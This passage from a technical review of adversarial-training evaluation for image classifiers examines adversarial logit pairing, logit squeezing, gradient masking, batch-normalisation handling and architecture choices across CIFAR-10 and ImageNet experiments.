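Summers and Dinneen tested whether smaller logits explain ALP's gain, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Logit variance on clean test images was 8.31 with PGD-AT and 4.02 with ALP, which confirmed that ALP shrinks the logits. They then added logit squeezing to plain adversarial training at a range of strengths. At the best strength, it recovered slightly more than half of ALP's gain under PGD-10. Adding squeezing to ALP lowered accuracy at every strength.

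This pattern suggests that ALP already provides as much logit regularisation as the model can benefit from. But "half of ALP's gain" refers to the gain under a ten-step attack, some of which may not be real. In a separate comparison, Summers and Dinneen trained only on adversarial images and tested with longer PGD attacks and the gradient-free attack SPSA.

| Training | PGD-20 | PGD-1000 | SPSA |
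|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 45.3 | 45.2 | 45.4 |
| ALP | 48.5 | 48.3 | 46.1 |
| Decoupled loss with smoothing and mixup | 51.0 | 51.1 | 47.9 |

SPSA finds more adversarial examples against ALP than 1,000-step PGD does, which is a sign of gradient masking. Under SPSA, ALP's lead over PGD-AT shrinks from 3.1 points to 0.7. Summers and Dinneen ran SPSA on only 1,000 images, so the remaining lead is seven images, too few to distinguish it from no lead.

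The last row shows a defence that they built from their analysis. It replaces the squared distance with

h(a, b) + β(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)

where h is the cross-entropy between the two sets of class probabilities and β sets the amount of shrinkage separately. This loss alone beat ALP by 1.9 points under PGD-10. The full version adds label smoothing and mixup, and its clean accuracy is 68.5%, compared with 74.0% for ALP. Summers and Dinneen don't report h without the shrinking terms, so their experiments measure the effect of shrinking without pairing but not of pairing without shrinking.

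### Logit pairing under stronger attacks

Mosbach and colleagues tested all three penalties on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, twice the usual limit. They trained a small 20-layer network and evaluated 1,000 test images. The weak attack takes ten steps of 2/255 from one starting point, and the strong one takes 400 steps of 4/255 from each of 100 starting points. "Mixed" training uses half clean and half adversarial images.

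| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 73.9 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Logit squeezing | 81.7 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Clean images with ALP | 71.5 | 23.6 | 10.7 |
| Mixed | 73.8 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
| Mixed with ALP | 70.4 | 21.8 | 10.5 |
| Adversarial images only | 65.7 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| Adversarial images only, with ALP | 65.7 | 19.0 | 6.4 |

Logit squeezing has the highest score under the weak attack and almost the lowest under the strong one. Shrinking the logits on its own therefore provides little or no robustness, and the same is true of label smoothing without adversarial training. Results on MNIST were similar. Larger steps and 10,000 restarts lowered the accuracy of logit squeezing from 70.6% to 5.0%. Accuracy was still 54.1% under SPSA with a single restart, which shows that gradient-free attacks can also fail on such models.

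ALP holds up better. Mosbach and colleagues report that it beats adversarial training by 3.4 points, but they compare ALP on clean images against mixed training. Comparing mixed training with and without ALP is fairer, and gives a lead of 3.2 points. When the classification loss uses only adversarial images, ALP leads by three points under the weak attack but trails by 0.3 points, or only three images, under the strong one.

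The same contrast appears on the other two datasets. With mixed training, ALP raises accuracy by 1.7 points on MNIST and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet. With adversarial images only, it lowers accuracy by 2.3 points on MNIST and raises it by 0.2 on Tiny ImageNet. One possible reason is that pairing makes up for the reduced weight that mixed training puts on adversarial images. On Tiny ImageNet, dropping the clean images from the classification loss raises accuracy from 9.4% to 16.3%, more than adding ALP does. But on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, dropping them lowers accuracy slightly, so this explanation can't cover every case.

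The choice of training attack mattered more than ALP in one of these experiments. The Tiny ImageNet models above were trained on attacks aimed at the least likely class. Switching the mixed baseline to untargeted training attacks raised its accuracy under attack from 9.4% to 17.9%, about twice ALP's gain. This is also higher than the 13.5% of the ALP model trained with targeted attacks. When both use untargeted attacks, ALP leads by 2.2 points, but its clean accuracy is 37.4%, compared with 54.7% for the baseline.

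More recent measurements with AutoAttack are also mixed. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes PGD-AT and ALP among its baselines. The table gives ALP's lead over PGD-AT in percentage points.

| Network and dataset | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | +2.08 | −0.20 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | −0.24 | −0.28 |
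| ResNet-18, SVHN | +0.12 | +2.65 |
| WRN-32-10, CIFAR-10 | +4.78 | +1.90 |
| WRN-32-10, CIFAR-100 | +0.46 | +0.46 |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, ALP's lead under PGD-20 disappears under AutoAttack, and ALP also lowers clean accuracy from 84.28% to 79.74%. Its lead of 1.90 points on WRN-32-10 looks more substantial, but the baseline there may be weak. Under PGD-20, PGD-AT scores 48.77% on WRN-32-10 and 50.29% on the much smaller ResNet-18, which suggests that robust overfitting or poorly chosen settings weakened the WRN-32-10 baseline.

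### The strength of the training attack

Xie and Yuille's best ALP model with standard batch normalisation scored 23.0% under PGD-2000, far above both their reproduction of the original and the result of Engstrom and colleagues. To find out why, they started from the published settings and changed seven of them one at a time. Six were the learning-rate schedule, the initial learning rate, the optimiser, the starting point of the training attack, the number of processors and the depth of the network. These changes raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 38.1% to as much as 50.2%. That gain would have misled anyone tuning the recipe with PGD-10, because accuracy under PGD-2000 stayed between 0.7% and 3.3%.

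The last change was to train with PGD-30 instead of PGD-10. This raised accuracy under PGD-2000 from 3.3% to 23.0%, but raised accuracy under PGD-10 by only 1.5 points. The PGD-30 training attack also used steps half as large, so the number of steps may not be the only cause.

The model without pairing gained almost as much from the same change. All figures below are accuracies under PGD-2000 for ResNet-152 models trained on mixed batches.

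| Training attack | Without pairing | With ALP | ALP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| PGD-10 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| PGD-20 | 13.6 | 19.2 | 5.6 |
| PGD-30 | 20.9 | 23.0 | 2.1 |

The ALP model trained with PGD-30 leads a baseline trained with PGD-10 by 19.8 points, but its lead over a baseline also trained with PGD-30 is only 2.1 points. This smaller lead depends on the number of attack steps. The PGD-30 baseline is 7.4 points ahead under a PGD-10 attack, and ALP overtakes it somewhere between 100 and 500 steps. Both models lose more than four points between 500 and 2,000 steps, so an even longer attack might change the gap again.

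The training attack matters much less for models trained only on adversarial images, which score 36.8% when trained with PGD-10 and 39.2% with PGD-30. Mixed training was therefore a poor baseline for ALP on ImageNet, and it outperforms ALP when clean and adversarial images have separate batch-normalisation statistics.

### Giving each part of a loss to the baseline

The experiments on ALP suggest a general procedure for any defence that adds a term to the loss.

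1. **Split the term.** Expand it algebraically and work out what each part would do if it were the only part. Multiplying all logits by a constant is a quick test for hidden shrinkage. Also list the changes that come with the term but don't appear in it, such as clean images in the batch or a different training attack.
2. **Train the combinations.** For ALP, this means four models: PGD-AT alone, with shrinkage only, with pairing only, and with both. All four need the same mixture of images and the same training attack. The shrinkage and pairing strengths should each get as much tuning as the new defence did.
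3. **Match the side effect.** The squeezing strength with the best accuracy may shrink the logits more or less than ALP does. A second control should use the strength that brings the variance of the logits to the same level, which in Summers and Dinneen's case was 4.02.
4. **Test every model with the same strong attacks,** including one without gradients. Otherwise the procedure may only divide up a gain that doesn't exist.
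5. **Report the separate gains as well as the joint one.** They often don't add up. In an invented example, shrinkage alone adds 1.0 point, pairing alone adds 1.0, and both together add 1.2. Shrinkage then accounts for 83% of the gain if it goes in first and 17% if it goes in last, so no single percentage describes its contribution.

Liu and colleagues' defence combines a new consistency loss with parameter interpolation. After each epoch, it mixes the current weights with those from the previous epoch and continues training from the result. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-32-10, the defence scores 53.83% under AutoAttack, 3.45 points above TRADES. With the same interpolation, TRADES scores 53.73%, which cuts the lead to 0.10 points. Almost all of the defence's advantage in robust accuracy therefore comes from the interpolation. The new loss does give higher clean accuracy, at 85.04% compared with 82.08%.

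### Controls for later consistency losses

The consistency loss of Liu and colleagues, called normalised mean square error (NMSE), comes close to the missing test of pairing without shrinkage. It divides each set of logits by its length before comparing them:

(1 − p) · ‖a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖‖² = 2(1 − p)(1 − cos φ)

where p is the model's confidence on the clean image. Rescaling the logits no longer changes the distance, so shrinking them doesn't reduce it.

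On ResNet-18, NMSE without interpolation scores 46.60% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.33% for PGD-AT and 46.13% for ALP. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 24.82%, 23.85% and 23.57%. Pairing only the directions of the logits therefore seems to raise robust accuracy by up to one point. It also avoids ALP's loss of clean accuracy, scoring 84.77% on CIFAR-10 compared with ALP's 79.74%. But NMSE also differs from ALP in its factor 1 − p, which gives more weight to images that the model classifies with low confidence. A cleaner test would remove that factor from NMSE or add it to ALP.

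TRADES needs a similar control. Its penalty compares probabilities instead of logits, so adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the penalty. But shrinking all the logits to zero would make every prediction uniform and remove the penalty, so it also favours smaller logits. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* notes that earlier critiques of logit pairing never tested TRADES, and leaves open whether the pairing term in TRADES adds real robustness. The closest to a control is the earlier estimate that adding label smoothing to PGD-AT but not TRADES would halve TRADES's lead on CIFAR-10.

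In TRADES, signs of masking became less common as the weight on the pairing term increased. In ten CIFAR-100 runs at each setting, all ten showed signs of masking with a weight of 1, seven with a weight of 3, and none with a weight of 6. In one run that the paper examines closely, the gradient of the pairing term spiked in the epoch when masking began, while the gradient of the classification loss stayed fairly steady. This links the masking to the pairing term, but a TRADES model with a small weight also gets little training against attacks, which may be why masking is more common at small weights.

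Other recent methods combine several changes. *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization* (2024) adds one penalty on clean logits and another that aligns clean and adversarial logits, so a baseline comparison needs to test each penalty separately. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) varies which layers its penalty compares and how it balances the clean and adversarial losses. It also finds that treating clean and adversarial images asymmetrically improves TRADES. These experiments show which design choices matter, but they don't separate the effect of agreement between clean and adversarial images from the effect of changing the size of the logits.

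## Handling batch normalisation in training and in attacks

ALP's advantage on ImageNet also depends on how the network handles batch normalisation (BN). When Xie and Yuille trained on mixed batches of clean and adversarial images with ordinary BN layers, adding ALP raised accuracy by 2.1 points, but it lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when they gave the two kinds of image separate BN layers.

Two networks can both have BN layers and still differ in three settings:

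- which training images share the same BN layers
- whether the layers are in train or eval mode during training, both while crafting adversarial images and while updating the weights
- whether they are in train or eval mode during the test

Sharing batch normalisation (BN) layers between clean and adversarial images can leave a model with almost no true robustness. The choice between BN's train and eval modes during training usually changes results by less than a point on CIFAR-10 and by up to three points on ImageNet. Switching the mode during testing can raise measured accuracy by tens of points, probably because the attack fails.

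### Separate BN layers on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille trained ResNet-152 networks with a 30-step PGD attack and tested them at ε = 16/255 against attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training images and normalisation | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and adversarial, shared BN | 78.0 | 56.2 | 20.9 |
| Adversarial only | 62.3 | 52.5 | 39.2 |
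| Clean and adversarial, separate BN | 64.4 | 51.8 | 38.3 |
| Clean and adversarial, group normalisation | 67.5 | 52.1 | 39.0 |

The model with shared BN is the most accurate on clean images and under PGD-10, but it trails the other three by more than 17 points under PGD-2000. Group normalisation computes its mean and variance from groups of channels within a single image, so the images in a batch don't affect each other.

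A network with separate BN has two copies of every BN layer and shares all its other weights. During training, clean images go through one copy and adversarial images through the other. At test time nobody knows which images are adversarial, so the tester has to choose one copy for all of them. The figures in the table come from the adversarial copy. With the clean copy, the same network classifies 79.3% of clean images correctly. A paper that reported 79.3% clean accuracy next to 38.3% robust accuracy would combine results from two different classifiers.

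The proportion of clean images also affects accuracy under attack, though not steadily. Xie and Yuille kept all the adversarial images in each batch and removed the clean ones in steps of 20%. Accuracy under PGD-2000 went from 20.9% to 20.3%, 15.3%, 29.1%, 32.1% and 39.2%. Keeping even 20% of the clean images therefore lowered accuracy by about seven points compared with removing them all.

ALP's disadvantage with separate BN appears only with the strongest training attack. The table shows ALP's lead under PGD-2000, in percentage points, when both models have separate BN. In the last column, both models also used stored BN statistics for the final ten epochs of training, as explained below.

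| Training attack | Separate BN | Separate BN, stored statistics at the end |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-5 | +1.7 | +1.2 |
| PGD-10 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| PGD-20 | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| PGD-30 | −3.0 | −1.8 |

ALP is ahead in six of these eight comparisons, so the reversal doesn't show that ALP generally does harm once BN is separate. Separating the BN layers had a much larger effect and always raised accuracy. Without ALP, the gain was 17.4 points for models trained with PGD-30 and 31.2 points for those trained with PGD-5.

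### Smaller perturbations and smaller datasets

Xie and Yuille found an exception on ImageNet with ε = 8/255, where models trained on mixed batches with shared BN stayed robust under strong attacks. They also cited earlier results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, where training with clean images had not destroyed robustness. They suggested that clean and adversarial images differ less in these cases, so one set of BN layers can serve both.

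Later experiments suggest the exception is unsafe. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024), Chenshuang Zhang, Chaoning Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with equal weight on clean and adversarial images. They separated the BN layers' statistics, μ and σ², from the learned scale γ and offset β. Where the network has two copies of a part, the table uses the adversarial copy.

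| Shared between clean and adversarial images | Clean, ε = 8/255 | PGD-10, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics, scale and offset | 88.06 | 49.75 | 7.03 | 0.48 |
| Statistics only | 81.86 | 50.99 | 44.63 | 23.43 |
| Scale and offset only | 85.49 | 49.39 | 42.96 | 10.64 |
| Nothing | 82.77 | 51.33 | 46.19 | 23.14 |

At ε = 8/255, the fully shared network is 1.58 points behind the fully separate one under PGD-10, but 39.16 points behind under AutoAttack. PGD-10 overstates the shared network's robust accuracy by at least 42.72 points. Someone who compared the two networks using PGD-10 as the only attack would probably prefer the shared one, because it is over five points more accurate on clean images.

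In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) found the same collapse on ImageNet at an even smaller limit, ε = 4/255. By the end of training, a ResNet-50 with shared BN had almost no robust accuracy, while one with separate BN had more than 34%. Their attacks were harder to resist than Xie and Yuille's because they were untargeted, so the exception may have depended on the test attack as well as on ε.

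The earlier CIFAR-10 results of Mosbach and colleagues don't fit this pattern. Under their strong attack, mixed training scored slightly higher than training on adversarial images alone. The difference may come from how the code batches the images. If a program puts clean and adversarial images into one batch, BN in train mode normalises them together. If it passes them through the network in two separate calls, each half gets its own batch statistics, even with a single set of BN layers, and only the stored averages mix the two. A paper may describe either program as "training on clean and adversarial images", so an auditor has to check how many calls the code makes.

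Even with separate BN, including clean images in training isn't worthwhile for robustness alone. A ResNet-18 that Pang and colleagues trained only on adversarial images scored 48.51% under AutoAttack, 2.32 points more than the network with fully separate BN. The two networks had nearly the same training recipe and almost the same clean accuracy.

### Why sharing BN layers hurts

Xie and Yuille explained the collapse with the two-domain hypothesis that clean and adversarial images come from different distributions, so one mean and variance can't describe both well. To support this, they plotted the two BN copies' stored statistics, which differed clearly.

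Rebuffi and colleagues showed that clean and adversarial images don't need separate statistics, so mixed statistics are not the whole problem. When the two kinds of image shared their statistics but had separate scales and offsets, the network was as robust as one with fully separate BN. Networks with layer or group normalisation, which never mix statistics between images, also lost most of their robustness when clean and adversarial images shared the scale and offset.

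The CIFAR-10 table mostly agrees. At ε = 16/255, separate scales and offsets alone match fully separate BN, while separate statistics alone recover less than half of the accuracy. At ε = 8/255, either part alone recovers most of it. The comparison at 16/255 is slightly uncertain, because Chenshuang Zhang and colleagues give 23.14% for the fully separate network in one place and 22.51% in others.

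Chenshuang Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in Xie and Yuille's plot. The statistics of a BN layer depend on the scales and offsets of the layers before it, and these differed between the clean and adversarial copies. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the statistics with the same scales and offsets, the values for clean and adversarial images nearly coincided. In another experiment, they swapped the statistics, normalising adversarial images with those from clean images and vice versa. Accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 16/255 was 22.40%, compared with 22.51% when each kind of image was normalised with its own statistics.

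Their alternative is a two-task hypothesis. Classifying clean images well and resisting attacks are different tasks that compete for the same weights, and the network needs some way to reconcile them. Three results support this:

- In a network with shared BN but two separate final layers, the adversarial layer scored 16.50% under AutoAttack at ε = 16/255, compared with 0.48% when the network shared everything.
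- Rebuffi and colleagues gave a vision transformer separate classification tokens for clean and adversarial images. A classification token is a learned vector that the transformer processes together with the image. The second token added 768 parameters to a network of 86 million, and robust accuracy on ImageNet was 49.87%. With everything shared, the transformer kept no robustness.
- Chenshuang Zhang and colleagues left everything shared and added a penalty on the difference between the predictions for clean and adversarial images. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.48% to 23.60%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.70% to 68.86%.

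The penalty in the last experiment is close to the one in TRADES and has the same aim as ALP. A pairing term may therefore look effective because it offsets the harm that mixed training does to the baseline. This would fit the earlier CIFAR-10 finding that ALP helped mixed training but not training on adversarial images alone. On ImageNet, however, ALP offset very little of the harm. The two penalties differ in form and the experiments differ in scale, so this explanation is still a conjecture.

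The results for group normalisation conflict. Xie and Yuille measured 39.0% accuracy under PGD-2000 with a shared scale and offset, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues saw robustness collapse. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their stronger, untargeted test attack. Their standard setup also trains with a two-step attack, whereas Xie and Yuille used 30 steps. A two-step training attack could also explain a collapse, since Xie and Yuille's shared-BN model had no robustness after training with weak attacks. Neither team tested one model under both conditions.

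### Train or eval mode while crafting training images

In train mode, every pass through the network, whether it crafts adversarial images or updates the weights, also changes the statistics that the BN layers store:

new stored mean = (1 − τ) · old stored mean + τ · batch mean

The variance follows the same rule, and τ is a small constant. Suppose τ = 0.1 and the training attack takes ten steps. If crafting happens in train mode, each batch updates the stored mean eleven times, ten with partly perturbed images and once with the finished ones. The finished adversarial images then account for only about 15% of the stored mean. If crafting happens in eval mode, the ten crafting passes do not change the stored mean, so it comes entirely from finished images.

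Pang and colleagues recommend eval mode, arguing that train mode could blur the distribution that the BN layers use at test time. The TRADES code already uses eval mode, while Mądry and colleagues use train mode, as do Rice and colleagues. To measure the effect, Pang and colleagues trained six architectures with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 in both modes. The table gives the change in percentage points from switching to eval mode.

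| Architecture | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | +0.96 | +0.06 | +0.24 |
| SENet-18 | +1.91 | −0.11 | +0.23 |
| DenseNet-121 | +0.95 | −0.11 | −0.34 |
| GoogleNet | +1.29 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| DPN26 | +0.89 | −0.47 | −0.20 |
| WRN-34-10 | +1.31 | −0.56 | −0.26 |

Crafting adversarial examples in eval mode raises clean accuracy in every case, by 1.22 points on average. Accuracy under AutoAttack rises in three cases and falls in three, with an average change of −0.04 points. Comparing defences with unmatched modes is therefore most misleading when a paper claims to have improved clean accuracy without losing robustness, because a one-point gain on clean images could come entirely from crafting in eval mode.

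Pang and colleagues also compared the two modes in eight other settings, which used wide residual networks with PGD-AT or one of its faster variants. Eval mode lowered accuracy under AutoAttack in all eight, by 0.12 to 0.81 points. The losses were largest in WRN-34-10 networks that also had label smoothing and the Softplus activation. For TRADES, eval mode raised accuracy in four of six settings, with changes from −0.59 to +1.13 points.

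The largest of these gains is probably partly noise. It comes from a pair of TRADES models trained with ε = 0.031 and a weight decay of 0.0005. With the same weight decay and an almost identical ε of 8/255, the change was −0.03. All the comparisons appear to use one training run per setting.

Blurred statistics can't easily explain these results, because sharper statistics should have improved robustness more reliably. Eval mode may instead make the training attack slightly weaker, because the attack targets a network that normalises with stored statistics, while the weight update uses the same network with batch statistics. Images crafted for one version may be a little less harmful to the other. Weaker training attacks usually give higher clean accuracy and lower robustness, which is roughly what happened with PGD-AT. Pang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't account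 for the gains for TRADES.

In released code, the switch between modes may be in the training loop or inside the attack function, and a program that switches to eval mode for the attack has to switch back before the weight update. Reading the code can miss a switch hidden in a library, but two quick tests settle the question:

1. Save the stored mean of one BN layer, craft a single batch of adversarial images, and compare. If the mean has changed, crafting took place in train mode.
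2. If it hasn't changed, keep one image fixed and replace the others in its batch while the network is in the same state. If the logits for the fixed image change, the layer is using batch statistics without storing them.

### Stored statistics at the end of training

Weight updates normally use batch statistics, while the finished network uses stored ones. In ordinary training the two are almost the same by the end. Xie and Yuille found that in adversarial training on ImageNet, the batch means had converged to the stored means but the variances still differed on some channels, so the tested network was not quite the one they had trained.

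To fix this, they used the stored statistics during the last ten of 110 training epochs, which needs no extra computation. Accuracy under PGD-2000 rose from 39.2% to 42.2% for the model trained on adversarial images alone. It rose by 1.6 points for mixed training with separate BN, and by 2.8 points when that model also used ALP. They repeated the test for the same three recipes with weaker training attacks, and all twelve combinations improved, by 1.3 to 3.3 points.

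Finishing training with stored statistics has a larger and more consistent effect than ALP had with separate BN. If a new defence does this and its baseline doesn't, the defence could gain about three points unrelated to its main idea. The gain is probably real robustness, since it holds after 2,000 attack steps, although Xie and Yuille did not confirm it with a gradient-free attack.

The same gain cannot be assumed on CIFAR-10, because Pang and colleagues changed only the mode used to craft adversarial examples, not the mode used for weight updates. Xie and Yuille also used batches of 4,096 images, compared with 128 for Pang and colleagues. Batch size itself had a modest effect. With stored statistics at the end of training, accuracy was between 41.9% and 43.3% for batches of 512 to 8,192 images, and was highest at 2,048.

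### Batch statistics at test time

In train mode, the other images in a batch can flip the sign of an image's normalised feature. For example, if a feature has a value of 3 for one image and values of 1, 1 and 3 for the other three images in the batch, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1. Ignoring the learned scale and offset, the next layer then receives +1 for the first image. If the other three values are 3, 5 and 5, the mean is 4 and the variance is still 1, so the next layer receives −1 for the same image.

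Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, point out that stacking BN layers amplifies such differences. Robust accuracy then depends on the batch size, which images are in the batch, and how many of them the attacker controls, as well as on the model and the threat model.

Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, proposed that stored statistics are a cause of vulnerability. A network trained on clean images stores clean statistics, which no longer fit when an attack shifts the features. To test this, the researchers took networks trained without adversarial examples and replaced the stored statistics with those of the test batch, without retraining. The attack was the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without a random start. The limits in the table are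 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and limit | Clean, stored | Clean, batch | BIM, stored | BIM, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 7.7 | 69.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.02 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 23.1 | 46.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 0.02 | 68.9 | 58.7 | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.008 | 62.7 | 63.5 | 4.0 | 18.0 |

On MNIST, accuracy under attack rises by more than 60 points. Whether any of this is real robustness depends on how the attack computed its gradients. An attack adapted to batch statistics has to account for how changing the images also changes the mean and variance. Awais and colleagues don't state whether theirs did. If they crafted the images using stored statistics and then tested them using batch statistics, they ran a transfer attack from one network to another. The label smoothing experiments showed that surviving a transfer attack is very weak evidence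 of robustness.

The attack also seems weak in general. On CIFAR-10 it left an undefended VGG-11 network with 63.61% accuracy even with stored statistics. A well-tuned PGD attack with an only slightly higher limit reduces most undefended networks to about zero accuracy.

Other experiments are evidence against the proposed mechanism. If clean statistics were the problem, replacing them with statistics from adversarial images should help. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) took a ResNet-20 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and updated its BN statistics on adversarial images, changing nothing else. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was between 0.1% and 0.4%, which was no improvement beyond sampling error. Chenshuang Zhang and colleagues recomputed the statistics of their clean BN copy on adversarial images, and it scored 0.00%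 under PGD-10. When they instead recomputed the statistics of the adversarial copy on clean images, accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, from 46.19% to 46.55%.

Matching the batch normalisation statistics to the attacked images is therefore not enough to make a network robust. The gains that Awais and colleagues measured more likely came from a mismatch between attack and test, or from the influence of the other images in the batch.

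Adversarial training reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. On CIFAR-10, using batch statistics raised accuracy under BIM, in relative terms, by 102% for an ordinarily trained network and by 30.5% for an adversarially trained one. If an evaluation script leaves only the new defence in train mode, even a fraction of that gain would exceed most published margins.

Awais and colleagues saw the practical drawback themselves. Their test batches held 128 images, and accuracy collapsed when the batches were small. They proposed a replacement called RobustNorm, which divides by a power of the range of feature values in the batch instead of by the standard deviation:

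y = (x − μ) / r^p

Here r is the largest value in the batch minus the smallest, and p is usually 0.2. For a ResNet-38, RobustNorm raised accuracy under BIM from 18.77% to 71.19%. One version uses a stored mean, but its range still comes from the test batch, so it has the same problem as BN in train mode. Without an attack that takes the range into account, the 71.19% is not evidence of robustness.

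The mode matters twice in an evaluation, once for the attack and once for the final prediction. The four combinations have different consequences.

| Attack | Prediction | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Eval mode | Eval mode | Each image stands alone, and the attack targets the network that makes the prediction |
| Train mode | Eval mode | The attack targets a different network, so accuracy may be too high |
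| Eval mode | Train mode | The same mismatch, and the result also depends on the batch |
| Train mode | Train mode | No mismatch, but the result depends on the batch and on how much of it the attacker controls |

A fair comparison normally uses the first combination for both models. A defence that uses batch statistics at test time also needs a threat model that specifies the batch. The attacker might control one image among clean ones, or all of them. If the attacker controls all the images, the attack should optimise them together, because changing one can help fool the network on another. Reporting accuracy for several batch sizes, including a batch size of one, would show how much the defence relies on the other images in the batch.

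### Whether BN makes networks vulnerable

Galloway and colleagues tested the broader claim that using BN at all makes a network less robust. They trained networks on clean images with and without BN. On CIFAR-10, BN raised a small VGG network's clean accuracy from 87.9% to 88.7% but lowered its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.9% to 35.7%. In ImageNet networks, BN lowered top-five accuracy by 8.5 to 11 percentage points.

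They state that these tests are not a formal security evaluation, and the perturbations were small. Their CIFAR-10 limit was 0.03 on images rescaled to values from −2 to 2, which is about 2/255 on the usual scale, a quarter of the standard limit.

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, confirmed the pattern and found that it also occurs with normalisation methods that don't use the other images in the batch. Under an attack with a small L2 limit, a ResNet-50 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images had an accuracy of 29.24% without normalisation, 9.15% with batch normalisation, 7.24% with layer normalisation and 6.43% with group normalisation.

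Benz and colleagues explain this by the features a network learns. Some patterns in an image predict its class but are so faint that a tiny perturbation can reverse them. Normalisation seems to make these non-robust features easier to learn. On a dataset with only these features, a network without BN never did better than guessing, while the same network with BN eventually learned them.

The weight decay used with BN can matter as much as BN itself. Galloway and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on MNIST images enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels and tested them with 100 steps of BIM. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

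| Weight decay | Without BN | With BN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 8.6 |
| 0.01 | 87.9 | 66.2 |

Batch normalisation (BN) reduces robustness by 44.6 points without weight decay and by 21.7 points with it. But the network with both BN and weight decay is 13 points more robust than the network with neither. Someone who compared only those two networks could therefore have concluded that BN makes networks more robust.

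All these networks trained on clean images, and most of them would have almost no robustness at the usual limits. When Benz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on adversarial images alone, BN made no visible difference to robust accuracy. They argue that adversarial training already discards the non-robust features that BN would otherwise help the network to learn. For two defences that train only on adversarial images, BN is therefore a less urgent worry than weight decay or the stopping rule. The evidence is thin, though, because it is mainly training curves rather than results under AutoAttack.

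Walter and colleagues tested whether BN layers could make an existing network more robust. They took the ResNet-20 trained on clean images, froze all the weights outside its BN layers, and continued with adversarial training. The table shows accuracy on the first 1,000 test images of CIFAR-10.

| What adversarial training changed | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9 | 0.2 |
| BN scale and offset | 22.9 | 14.7 |
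| BN statistics, scale and offset | 70.3 | 29.5 |
| The whole network, from scratch | 82.3 | 41.6 |

The BN layers hold only 0.15% of the network's parameters, yet retraining them recovers about 70% of the robust accuracy of full adversarial training. Walter and colleagues suggest that the learned scales switch off some of the fragile features. When they trained only the BN layers of a network with random weights, robust accuracy was just 2.0%, so the layers can only select from useful features the network already has. These results don't contradict those of Galloway and colleagues, because Walter and colleagues never removed BN. They show that BN doesn't inherently hinder robustness and that its effect depends on what the network trains on.

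Removing BN from adversarial training has given mixed results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet without normalisation layers. It reached 74.06% clean accuracy and 23.56% under PGD, compared with 59.28% and 13.57% for adversarial training with BN. However, Rebuffi and colleagues, citing a discussion on the code's issue page, report that removing BN reduces robustness against stronger attacks. Networks with shared BN can also look robust under PGD and fail under AutoAttack, so the ten-point gain under PGD doesn't settle whether removing BN helps.

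## Matching architecture, activation function and model size

Removing batch normalisation, adding or widening layers, and choosing another activation function all change the network itself. Such changes can raise robust accuracy by more than a typical new defence does. Pang and colleagues trained the seven networks below on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT, keeping all other settings the same. Accuracies are percentages at ε = 8/255.

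| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | 6.2 | 83.97 | 53.76 | 48.73 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.1 | 85.38 | 56.22 | 51.58 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| SENet-18 | 11.3 | 82.20 | 54.01 | 48.72 |
| DPN26 | 11.6 | 83.67 | 53.88 | 48.50 |
| WRN-34-10 | 48.3 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| WRN-34-20 | 186 | 86.97 | 57.57 | 53.26 |

Pang and colleagues list sizes four times as large for the first six networks, probably because they counted megabytes and each parameter takes four bytes. The size of WRN-34-20 comes from Gowal and colleagues.

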